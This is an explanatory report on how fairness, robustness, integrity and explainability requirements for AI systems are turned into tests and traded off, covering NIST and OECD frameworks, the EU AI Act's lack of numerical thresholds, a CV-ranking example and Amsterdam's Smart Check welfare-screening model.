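# Trade-offs among fairness, robustness, integrity and explainability requirements for AI systems

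## Four requirements and how each becomes a test

Governments, standards bodies and companies commonly require artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be fair to the people they affect, robust to changing conditions and attacks, secure against tampering (integrity), and explainable. Checking these four requirements means turning each into something measurable, and a change that improves one measurement can worsen another. For example, a bank that simplifies its credit model so that customers can follow its decisions may find that the model now misjudges more customers.

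Most AI systems are built around a model, which is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers from data. The trained model takes an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, and produces an output, such as a score, a label or a text.

### Where the requirements come from

The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised in 2023 and 2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It contains five principles. Fairness is part of the principle on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. Two others cover "transparency and explainability" and "robustness, security and safety".

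A few weeks earlier, an expert group advising the European Union had presented a longer list in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Its seven requirements include technical robustness and safety, non-discrimination and fairness, and transparency, which covers explaining decisions in a way that suits the listener. In 2020 the group added a self-assessment checklist for developers. The guidelines are not binding, but the EU has since written legal duties on the same themes into its AI Act.

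The main reference in the United States is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "secure and resilient", "explainable and interpretable" and "fair with harmful bias managed". NIST is revising the framework. A White House plan of July 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, so the passages on fairness may change in the next version.

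The OECD describes its principles as complementary, while NIST is more direct about conflicts between requirements. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter of NIST's framework on the seven characteristics, warns that addressing them one at a time will not make a system trustworthy, because "tradeoffs are usually involved". For instance, an organisation may have to choose between accuracy and a model that people can interpret. Analyses can establish that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but they "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". NIST says the choice depends on the values at stake in the particular setting, and that whoever makes it should do so openly and be able to justify it.

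### What each requirement covers

Fairness concerns how a system treats different people, especially whether it disadvantages some groups. NIST links it to equality, equity and the management of harmful bias, and acknowledges that views of it differ between cultures. Computer scientists use narrower definitions. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) distinguishes individual fairness, meaning equal treatment of each person, from group fairness, meaning similar outcomes or error rates across groups. The two definitions can rank the same models in opposite order. According to the paper, the fairest model in the individual sense is the one with the lowest error rates for the largest share of individuals, even if a small minority bears most of the remaining errors.

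A fairness metric is a number used to compare groups. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality* (Cresswell, 2025) gives a simple one, accuracy disparity, which is the model's highest accuracy for any group minus its lowest. If a model is right for 94% of men and 88% of women, the disparity is six percentage points. A system without such a gap can still be unfair. NIST gives the example of a system with reasonably balanced predictions that people with disabilities cannot use.

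Robustness, in the international definition that NIST adopts, is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". It differs from accuracy, which developers usually measure under the conditions they expect, and from resilience, the ability to return to normal after something has gone wrong. Circumstances may change without anybody intending it, as when a model trained on daylight photographs is given pictures taken at night. This difference between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. An attacker may also change the input deliberately, and adversarial robustness is the ability to keep producing correct outputs when such changes are small.

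The attack reverses the logic of training. Training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss *L*, a number that measures how wrong the model is. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and searches near a genuine input *x*ᵢ, whose correct label is *y*ᵢ, for the version that raises the loss most. Cresswell defines the attack as a search for a maximum. With δ for the change to the input, the attacker looks for:

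$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\ x_i + \delta,\ y_i)$$

The condition under "max" requires the altered input to stay within a distance ε of the original. A small ε keeps the change invisible to a person. A claim of adversarial robustness therefore means little without the value of ε and the distance metric.

Integrity is the protection of training data, model and outputs against unauthorised or corrupting change. Security is broader because it also includes confidentiality (preventing outsiders from reading what they should not) and availability (keeping the system running). Integrity is the least visible of the four requirements in the AI frameworks. It appears in none of the OECD's five headings, NIST mentions it inside "secure and resilient", and the EU experts refer to the "quality and integrity of the data" under privacy and data governance. The *Trustworthiness* vocabulary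 from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (ISO/IEC, 2022) does define integrity, with separate definitions for data and systems. However, it covers information technology as a whole, and its examples of trustworthiness characteristics include neither fairness nor explainability.

"Integrity" also has another meaning in AI policy. The OECD revised its AI principles in 2024 partly to safeguard "information integrity" in view of generative AI. Later that year, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Information Integrity* (2024) defined the term as the result of an information environment that gives people access to accurate, reliable and plural sources. That definition describes a whole society's supply of information. For a single AI system, the requirement is that what it tells people should be accurate and not misleading. A chatbot that invents a court case fails this requirement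 even if nobody has tampered with its files. Below, "integrity" without a qualifier means protection against tampering.

Data poisoning, the corruption of training data to change what a model learns, falls under both integrity and robustness. NIST lists it among common security concerns, and Sanderson and colleagues include attacks during training in their definition of robustness. Both classifications are reasonable because altering the data violates integrity, while robustness concerns whether a model trained on the altered data still behaves properly.

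The defences therefore differ, and one can succeed where the other fails. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, covers how to protect the data used to train and operate AI. It recommends digital signatures to verify trusted revisions and records of where data came from, as CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025) reports. A signature reveals any change made after signing, but it doesn't help if the web pages were poisoned before the developer collected and signed them. In that case, only a training method that tolerates some bad data can help. The guidance also treats data drift as a risk, according to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*. Drift can occur without an attacker, so in this report's terms it is mainly a problem of distribution shift.

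Explainability is harder to separate from related concepts because writers use the terms differently. NIST uses transparency for "what happened" in the system, explainability for "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability for "why", including what the output means to the user. Computer scientists usually call a model interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to follow how inputs produce the output, as with a short decision tree. The alternative is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the fact.

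LIME, a widely used method of the second type, takes one case, looks at how the complex model behaves near it, and fits a simple weighted sum to that behaviour. The weights serve as the explanation, showing, for example, how much income and length of employment each counted. Because the weighted sum is only an approximation, the explanation can be clear and persuasive yet have low fidelity, meaning that it doesn't closely match what the model computes. A full listing of a neural network's arithmetic has perfect fidelity but is useless to nearly everyone.

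### The parts of a testable specification

NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future international standard on assessing AI, defines testing as a "strictly specified determination" of measurable characteristics by a repeatable procedure. Evaluation is broader and may include methods such as user interviews. Verification checks a system against its specification, while validation checks whether the system meets the needs of its intended use and so requires knowledge of the user and the setting. A system can pass verification but fail validation if its specification doesn't suit the intended use.

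A test on its own produces a number. To obtain a pass or a fail, someone must also decide which number is good enough. A testable specification therefore needs:

- a metric, the quantity to calculate;
- a dataset or population, the cases on which to calculate it;
- a procedure, the steps that another tester could repeat;
- a limit, the value that separates a pass from a fail.

The following examples use invented figures.

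| Requirement | Metric | Population | Procedure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Gap between women and men in the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model flags as risky | 20,000 past loans with known outcomes | Run the final model once, at the score threshold the bank will use | At most 2 percentage points |
| Robustness | Share of images still classified correctly under attack | 10,000 images kept out of training | Apply a named attack for 50 steps, changing no pixel by more than 3% of its range | At least 60% |
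| Integrity | Share of files that match their signed record | Every training file and model file | Recheck all signatures before training and again before release | 100% |
| Explainability | Share of test points where the explanation's simple model and the real model agree | 1,000 refused applications | Make 200 small variations of each application and compare the two decisions | At least 95% |

Each row's test covers only part of its requirement. The fairness test cannot include people the bank turned away in the past, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid. The robustness test covers one attack, and a stronger one may succeed. Files can be poisoned before they are signed. An explanation can have high fidelity without helping an applicant understand the refusal or contest it, although the OECD principles call for information that serves both purposes.

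Changing any of the four parts can reverse the result for the same model, and the frameworks do not specify them. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and "precise threshold values" to human judgment, and acknowledges in its 2025 outline that some requirements cannot be turned into testable criteria. Its more recent *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft published in August, likewise offers a four-stage method for building assessments around an organisation's own objectives.

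### Three error rates from one table

Many fairness metrics compare error rates, which all come from the same small table. Suppose a tax office uses a model to flag returns for audit. Of 1,000 returns, 100 contain a serious error. After auditing every return as an experiment, the office can compare the model's flags with the truth:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error | 80 | 20 | 100 |
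| No serious error | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

A table like this is called a confusion matrix. The base rate is the share of returns that actually contain a serious error, here 10%.

The selection rate is the share of all returns that the model flags (170 out of 1,000, or 17%). The false positive rate is the share of returns that the model flags among those it should not flag (90 out of 900, or 10%). The false discovery rate is the share of flagged returns that should not have been flagged (90 out of 170, or about 53%).

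The last two rates have the same numerator, the 90 wrongly flagged taxpayers, but different denominators. An honest taxpayer has a one in ten chance of an unnecessary audit, while an auditor who opens a flagged file finds nothing seriously wrong more than half the time. Both rates are correct, so a defender of the model could cite the first and a critic the second.

Overall accuracy is no substitute, because a model that flagged nobody would score higher than this one without finding any errors. It would be right on 900 returns, or 90%, while this model is right on 890, or 89%.

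### Comparing models on several measures

When there is more than one measure, the "best" model may not exist. Suppose a developer has trained three image classifiers and tested each for accuracy on ordinary images and on attacked images:

| Model | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 30% |
| B | 89% | 55% |
| C | 87% | 50% |

Model B beats C on both measures, so these figures give no reason to choose C. Choosing B over A lowers ordinary accuracy by five points but raises accuracy under attack by 25. A and B lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of achievable systems that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. The frontier narrows the choice to A and B, but which is better depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm a mistake would do.

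The frontier depends on which measures the developer includes. If C is a short decision tree that a person can follow, and A and B are neural networks, adding explainability to the comparison puts C back on the frontier. Three trained models also give only an estimate of what is achievable. If someone later builds a model D that scores 94% and 50%, A is no longer on the frontier, and part of what seemed to be lost by requiring robustness was lost only because the developer used A.

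### Why requirements conflict

A measured loss on one requirement after an improvement on another can have several causes, which call for different responses.

Some demands are logically incompatible. If the tax office covers two regions with 1,000 returns each, and serious errors occur in 10% of returns in the first and 30% in the second, a perfect model would flag 100 returns in the first and 300 in the second. Requiring the same selection rate in both regions therefore rules out a perfect model. If the office flags 200 in each, it audits at least 100 taxpayers in the first region whose returns have no serious errors and misses at least 100 serious errors in the second. Researchers have proved related conflicts between common error-rate metrics. Better engineering can't resolve these conflicts, so the office has to give up or relax one of the demands.

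Other conflicts come from too little data. NIST gives the example of privacy-protecting techniques, which can reduce accuracy when data are sparse and so affect decisions about fairness. Sanderson and colleagues report that training for adversarial robustness may raise accuracy when the training set is small but is likely to lower it when the set is large. They explain that a model trained on few examples can overfit, learning accidental details of those examples. Robustness training discourages overfitting, but this helps less when data are plentiful.

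Scarce data also make the measurement unreliable. If a test set contains only 50 minority-group members who should not be flagged, and the model flags five of them, the estimated false positive rate is 10%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. That margin is too large to check reliably whether the gap between groups is within a two-point limit.

The effect of fairness provisions on accuracy also depends on whether the data can change. In the same catalogue, Sanderson and colleagues summarise recent literature as indicating that fairness provisions never improve accuracy and typically hinder it. There is good reason to expect this when a constraint is added to a fixed model and a fixed dataset. The constraint restricts the parameter values that training may choose from, and the best of the remaining values cannot fit the training data better than the best of the full set.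 The argument does not extend to a developer who responds to a gap by collecting more and better examples from the badly served group, which may improve both fairness and accuracy.

Requirements that are otherwise compatible can conflict when effort or money is limited. NIST notes in its outline that complex systems increase the number of situations one might want to evaluate, while organisations have finite time and resources. A team with one month for testing may have to choose between a thorough fairness audit and a thorough attack exercise. Adversarial training, the standard defence against adversarial examples, also takes resources. It replaces ordinary training inputs with attacked ones, so the developer must repeat the attacker's search throughout training. If each search takes ten steps, the computation grows roughly elevenfold. A company with a fixed budget may then have less left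 for everything else, but a larger budget would remove that conflict.

Finally, the implementation may be poor. In the classifier example, someone using model C can switch to B and improve on both measures. Cresswell cites similar work in which carefully chosen interventions support both fairness and robustness, although other fairness interventions moved training examples closer to the model's decision boundary, where a small change by an attacker is enough to alter the result. In text classification, Sanderson and colleagues describe how training a model to be robust to substituted words, such as words for a protected group, also improved fairness. A new method can also replace one problem with another. Adding a post hoc explanation to a complex model leaves its accuracy unchanged, unlike replacing it with a simpler model, but the developer then has to worry about the explanation's fidelity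 to the model.

It is often unclear why improving a system on one requirement makes it worse on another. Cresswell set out to collect these negative interactions, so the survey is good evidence that they occur across many pairs of requirements but weak evidence of how often they are unavoidable. In one such interaction, adversarial training tends to widen the differences in accuracy between classes. Researchers have attributed this to how features are distributed across groups, to some classes being intrinsically harder, and to bias the model picked up in an earlier stage of training. If the last explanation is right, a better starting model should narrow the gap. If some classes really are harder, a new starting model may change little, and someone will have to decide how large a gap to accept.

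## The EU AI Act: legal duties without numerical limits

The European Union's AI Act requires fairness, robustness, security and explainability in the AI systems it classifies as high-risk, but it sets no numerical limit for any of them. The company behind a system must choose a metric and a limit, test the system against them before selling it, and be able to justify the choice to the authorities.

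A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may serve one of the purposes in Annex III, which include recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do (Annex I). Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and fewer fall on the deployer, which uses it. For a CV-ranking tool, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the employer.

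### When the duties apply

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties for Annex III systems were to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the new timetable, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the duties start on:

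- 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include hiring tools;
- 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

Many existing systems will stay outside the rules even then. A system already on the market when the duties start must comply only if its design later changes significantly, and new copies of an unchanged system are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change. The exemption gives providers a reason to leave a flawed tool alone, because retraining it to close a gap between groups might count as a significant change and trigger all the duties at once.

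The Act's high-risk requirements have been delayed, and as of December 2026 no authority can enforce them. Some providers may be preparing early, but nobody can yet show that the requirements have made a system fairer or more robust, or that complying with them has reduced accuracy.

### What the articles require

The European Commission's website reproduces the Act article by article, including Article 9 on risk management, Article 10 on data, Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 86 on explanations of decisions.

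The Act addresses fairness mainly through requirements on data. Under Article 10, providers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to harm health or safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must take "appropriate measures" against any they find. The data must be "sufficiently representative" of the people the system is for and reflect the setting in which it will operate. The article specifies no fairness metric or maximum gap between groups.

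Robustness and integrity fall under Article 15, which requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. A system must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, while technical solutions against attackers must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" and, where appropriate, address data poisoning and adversarial examples. Taken literally, "as resilient as possible" would put robustness ahead of cost and accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the "appropriate level" in the article's first paragraph.

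Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that lawyers and computer scientists also divide the subject differently. In the Act, robustness concerns unintended causes such as distribution shift, while cybersecurity concerns deliberate attacks, so what researchers call adversarial robustness mostly falls under cybersecurity. The EU's 2019 expert guidelines put resistance to attack under robustness, but the Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its first draft of the law. One recital, a non-binding explanatory passage, still follows the old usage.

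A high-risk system certified under the EU's Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the certificate covers that requirement. But the two laws define cybersecurity differently, because the Cybersecurity Act includes accidental causes as well as attacks. The 2026 amendment added a similar route to compliance for products that meet the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act.

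Nolte and colleagues find other gaps that affect testing. The Act regulates whole systems, while most research tests models. A CV-ranking model might be easy to fool even if the system around it, with input checks and a human reviewer, is not. The Act also does not specify what part accuracy plays in measuring robustness, or define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance. A provider can't tell from the text how often to repeat a test, or how large a drop in the result counts as inconsistent performance.

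The Act's explainability duties serve both deployers and the people affected by decisions. Article 13, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to make systems transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Article 86 gives an affected person the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right covers most Annex III systems, but only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

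Article 86 sets no minimum fidelity for explanations and doesn't specify what a rejected applicant should be able to do with one. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That test would be more demanding than clarity, because the applicant would need to know which facts to dispute.

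It is unclear whether a rejected applicant could rely on this right before December 2027. Article 86 is outside the postponed part of the Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. However, the right applies to decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027.

### Balancing the requirements

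Article 9(4) deals directly with trade-offs. When providers choose measures against risks, they must give "due consideration" to how the requirements interact and aim for "an appropriate balance" when meeting them.

Suppose job applicants hide keywords in white text, which a recruiter cannot see but a ranking model reads. The provider adds a filter that rejects files with unusual formatting. This improves security by stopping most of the cheating, but it makes the system less fair because it also rejects CVs from blind applicants whose software formats files differently. Article 9(4) requires the provider to consider this side effect. The provider might send suspicious files to a recruiter instead of rejecting them, which protects the blind applicants but takes staff time.

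Article 9(4) does not rank the requirements or set a rate for trading one against another. Each requirement remains binding, so a provider cannot drop any of them. Providers have room to balance them mainly because the duties use words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently". The balancing covers only the requirements in the same section of the Act, Articles 8 to 15. The right to an explanation in Article 86 is in a different chapter, so an employer cannot cite Article 9(4) as a reason for giving a worse explanation.

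After the balancing, the remaining risk must be "acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. Article 9(5) doesn't specify who decides this. In most cases the provider assesses its own compliance, so the provider decides first.

Article 9(8) requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Fixing these in advance prevents a provider from running ten tests and reporting the one that looks best. It protects less against low standards, because the paragraph does not forbid relaxing a threshold after a failed test and testing again.

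### From purpose to threshold: a CV-ranking tool

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices behind such a test: which metrics to select, how to balance them, how to measure them, and where to set the threshold. Each is a technical decision that also involves judging which harms are acceptable. The paper's example is software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The same choices apply to a hypothetical tool that ranks CVs.

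The provider first has to define the intended purpose. The tool could rank applications for a recruiter who will read them all, or it could produce a shortlist and reject everyone else. A ranking mistake delays a good applicant, while a shortlisting mistake ends the application. If the provider chooses the shortlist because employers want to save time, it has already weighed employers' interests against those of applicants.

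The tool can then do harm by leaving out a qualified applicant, who loses the chance of a job, or by including an unqualified one, whose CV wastes a recruiter's time. Somebody also has to define "qualified". If the label comes from past hiring decisions, any bias in those decisions becomes part of the test. Article 10 requires providers to examine such assumptions about what their data represent, but it cannot supply a correct definition.

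Suppose the provider tests three versions on 1,000 past applications, of which 200 came from qualified people (120 men and 80 women):

| Version | Shortlist | Overall accuracy | Qualified men shortlisted | Qualified women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 91.6% | 102 of 120 (85%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| B | 200 | 90.0% | 90 of 120 (75%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| C | 300 | 85.6% | 110 of 120 (92%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |

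Version A has the highest accuracy, a measure that counts both kinds of error equally. It misses 42 qualified people and includes 42 unqualified ones. Version C, the same model with a longer shortlist, misses only 22 qualified people but includes 122 unqualified ones. If missing a qualified applicant is more than four times as bad as including an unqualified one, C does less harm than A. The data cannot establish what the ratio should be. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that using any ratio is a value judgment, since it assumes that one kind of harm can be weighed against the other.

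Using a fairness metric leads to a third answer. The gap between men and women is 15 percentage points in A, about seven in C and zero in B, so a provider that looks only at the gap would choose B. But B closes the gap mostly by missing more qualified men, and it shortlists a smaller share of both qualified men and qualified women than C does. The extra burden under C falls on the recruiter.

Combining metrics into one score hides these decisions. Two common metrics are recall *R*, the share of qualified people who reach the shortlist, and precision *P*, the share of the shortlist that is qualified. The F-score combines them:

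$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

A larger β gives recall more influence. With β = 1, version A scores 79% and C scores 71%. With β = 2, A still scores 79% but C scores 81%. Changing β thus reverses their order, and its effect is hard to interpret because it is not proportional. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore favour reporting metrics separately. The Act's documentation rules already require providers to give accuracy figures for relevant groups and justify their metrics, but do not explicitly require a breakdown of combined scores.

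The test contains only 80 qualified women, so version B's measured gap of zero has a margin of error of about 12 points. To show with the usual 95% confidence that the gap is below five points, the provider would need nearly 600 qualified people of each sex, even if the measured gap were exactly zero. Smaller groups, such as women over 55 or women from an ethnic minority, would need their own large samples. The provider therefore also has to decide which groups justify the expense, and bias against an untested group may go unnoticed.

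The last step is the threshold. Here are some limits that a provider could defend:

- at least 91% overall accuracy, which only A meets;
- a measured gap of at most five points, which only B meets;
- at least 80% of qualified people shortlisted in each group, which only C meets.

A provider could write any of these into its test plan under Article 9(8). Comparing the tool with human recruiters might help, but the provider would have to decide whether to use the average recruiter or the best one, and whether the tool must outperform that recruiter on every metric.

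### Sensitive data for bias tests

The provider in this example can compare men and women if applicants state their sex. Comparing ethnic groups or people with disabilities is harder, because EU data protection law treats ethnicity and health as special categories of data and generally prohibits their use. A fairness test can therefore conflict with privacy before anyone has trained a model.

Article 10(5) of the original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment replaced this exception with a broader one in a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An employer could rely on it to check a CV-ranking tool for bias using data about its own applicants. Article 4a already applies, so that providers can test for bias before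 the main duties start.

The processing must still be "strictly necessary", and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The National Law Review reported that in January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies had recommended keeping the strict necessity test and clearly limiting the scope.

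These safeguards make testing harder. If no other party may access the data, an outside auditor may be unable to repeat the fairness test. Once the provider has deleted the data, it cannot use the same people to check whether an update has brought the bias back. For deployers and for systems that are not high-risk, the new exception also permits looking for bias but, as Article 4a states, does not require it.

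### Standards and verification

The Act relies on harmonised standards for technical detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the Commission's request. Using them is voluntary, but a provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal.

The Commission originally asked for the standards by 30 April 2025. CEN and CENELEC have since published EN 18286, on quality management, which covers how a provider organises its work, not how well its system must perform. The standards on bias, on accuracy and robustness, and on cybersecurity are still drafts.

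No standard in force under the Act sets a numerical limit for fairness, accuracy or robustness, and the draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is unlikely to set one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover how to select, measure and document metrics, but to let providers decide what levels are acceptable. They argue that European standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value, and that scientists have not agreed on acceptable error rates across so many uses. The draft was still being written in January 2026, so this could change. The drafts on bias and cybersecurity could also turn out differently, though they face the same difficulty. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks, and researchers have built some that apply the Act to language models, but these have no legal force.

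*Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for auditors, which links the Act's duties to specific checks. The checks are either controls, which examine procedures and documents, or tests, which examine how the system behaves. Each check applies to one or more of four targets: the data, the model, the development processes and the final product.

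The framework has seven entries for robustness and safety. Five are tests, covering extreme loads, changes in the data, deliberately induced faults, simulated attacks, and whether the model's stated confidence matches its performance. The other two are controls, which check for backup components and for a way to hand over to a person. None of the seven has a pass mark, and for several an auditor checks only whether a test took place. For the CV-ranking tool, an auditor would confirm that somebody had tried attacks such as hidden keywords, but the framework doesn't specify how many successful attacks are too many. Buscemi and colleagues present the framework as a starting point, and it is useful for finding missing work but not for deciding whether a thoroughly tested system is good enough.

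### Who should set the limits?

The main argument for leaving thresholds to providers is that acceptable performance depends on the use. In the melanoma example, software that replaces a dermatologist's check-up should do better than dermatologists. Software that adds a check for people who would otherwise see only a general practitioner could be useful at a lower level of performance. A single limit would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Limits written into law would also become outdated quickly as the technology improved. For these reasons, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work, but they warn that giving providers this flexibility also allows harmful choices.

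One objection to letting providers set their own limits is that they can choose limits their products already meet. In its impact assessment, quoted by Nolte and colleagues, the Commission accepted that businesses would have to make sure their products work anyway, and justified the rules as a way to make "substandard operators" improve. Letting those operators choose their own limits is a weak way to make them improve.

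Market pressure is unlikely to correct the problem in hiring. An employer will complain about unqualified people on the shortlist, but not about qualified people the tool left out, because it never meets them. The wrongly excluded applicants are not the provider's customers, and the accuracy figures that Article 15 requires go into instructions written for the employer. Authorities can examine the provider's choices, but outsiders often lack the access and resources to do this well.

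Regulators could still set limits for a single use, even though the argument against uniform thresholds is convincing. They could require every CV-ranking tool to shortlist a minimum share of qualified applicants from each group without applying that limit to melanoma detection. They would still have to define "qualified" for very different jobs, which may be the harder problem. A more modest rule could fix the metric and a minimum test size but let the provider choose the threshold, so that buyers could at least compare tools.

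The Act already provides a way to start such comparisons. The amended Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. Once the duties apply, an equality body investigating hiring tools could compare several providers' thresholds and ask why one accepts a 15-point gap and another does not.

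## Amsterdam's welfare screening model

Amsterdam spent several years building Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city chose a fairness metric, found that the model did badly on it, and corrected the model. When the city tried the corrected model on new applications, the bias reversed, and the city stopped the project in November 2023.

The case is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists several versions of the model and ran their tests on data it could not legally share. Lighthouse Reports investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse's *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the methods and error rates, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) covers the project's history.

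### Purpose

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, which may delay payment. The city finds no evidence of wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations, according to figures a city adviser gave the journalists.

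The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year. It also wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those it did investigate, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Avoiding bias mattered politically because the national government had used risk profiles in a childcare benefits scandal, wrongly accusing nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants.

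According to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch government database, one employee first checked whether an application flagged by Smart Check deserved investigation. A second employee investigated it, and a third made the final decision on the application.

### How the model calculated a score

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of interpretable model. Such a model has a separate curve for each feature, meaning each fact it uses about an applicant. The curve converts the feature's value into points for or against investigation. The model adds up the points and turns the total into a risk score *s* between 0 and 1. For 15 features, the standard form of the method is:

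$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{15}(x_{15})$$

Here β₀ is the same starting value for everyone, and *f*₁ is the curve for the first feature, *x*₁. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56, which means a total above about 0.24 in this form.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting value is −0.2. An applicant gets +0.3 for having received benefits before, +0.4 for having three addresses on file, and −0.2 for everything else. The total is 0.3, which gives a score of 0.57, so the model flags the application. If the same applicant had one address on file, and that added 0.1 instead of 0.4, the total would be 0 and the score 0.50, and the model would not flag the application.

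At the start of training, all the curves are flat. The training algorithm fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors using one feature, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve. It then moves on to the next feature, cycling through the features many times. This gradual correction of errors is called boosting. Since each step uses only one feature, the model remains a sum of separate curves. The method can also add terms for selected pairs of features, which a person can read as a two-way table.

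The curves can bend, so the model can give many points for a third address and none for a second, which an ordinary weighted sum cannot do. The model consists of these curves, so an explanation based on them has perfect fidelity.

The city chose this method so that staff could see which data had led to a flag. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the city's general guide for its developers, recommends interpretable models partly because they make bias easier to diagnose. Smart Check's 15 features included previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity.

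### Which errors to equalise

The handbook includes a decision tree for choosing a fairness metric. The developer first decides whether to compare selection rates or errors, then whether the labels are trustworthy, and then whether the intervention helps or hurts people. An investigation hurts those who did nothing wrong, so the relevant errors are false positives. The developer must still choose among the false discovery rate, the false positive rate and the number of false positives as a share of the whole group.

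For Smart Check, the city chose to equalise the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in each group. It wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly, and argued that using the false discovery rate would focus too narrowly on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

The chosen metric also has a practical advantage, which the handbook mentions. The city can calculate it from the size of each group and the number of wrong flags, without knowing how many faulty applications the model missed. To calculate the false positive rate, the city must also establish which unflagged applications were sound.

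The choice was not obvious even within the city government. The City of Amsterdam followed a similar tree for another model, which selected addresses for investigation, and chose the false positive rate because it was most concerned about unwarranted investigations. The same concern could have led it to choose that metric for welfare applicants.

### The first results

The city trained the first model on 3,400 past investigations and tested it on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and men were 14% more likely than women.

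The city also examined its caseworkers, which organisations seldom do before replacing a human process. Unlike the first model, the caseworkers were more likely to investigate women and Dutch nationals without cause. Overall, Lighthouse found that the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers.

Lighthouse published these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
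|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |

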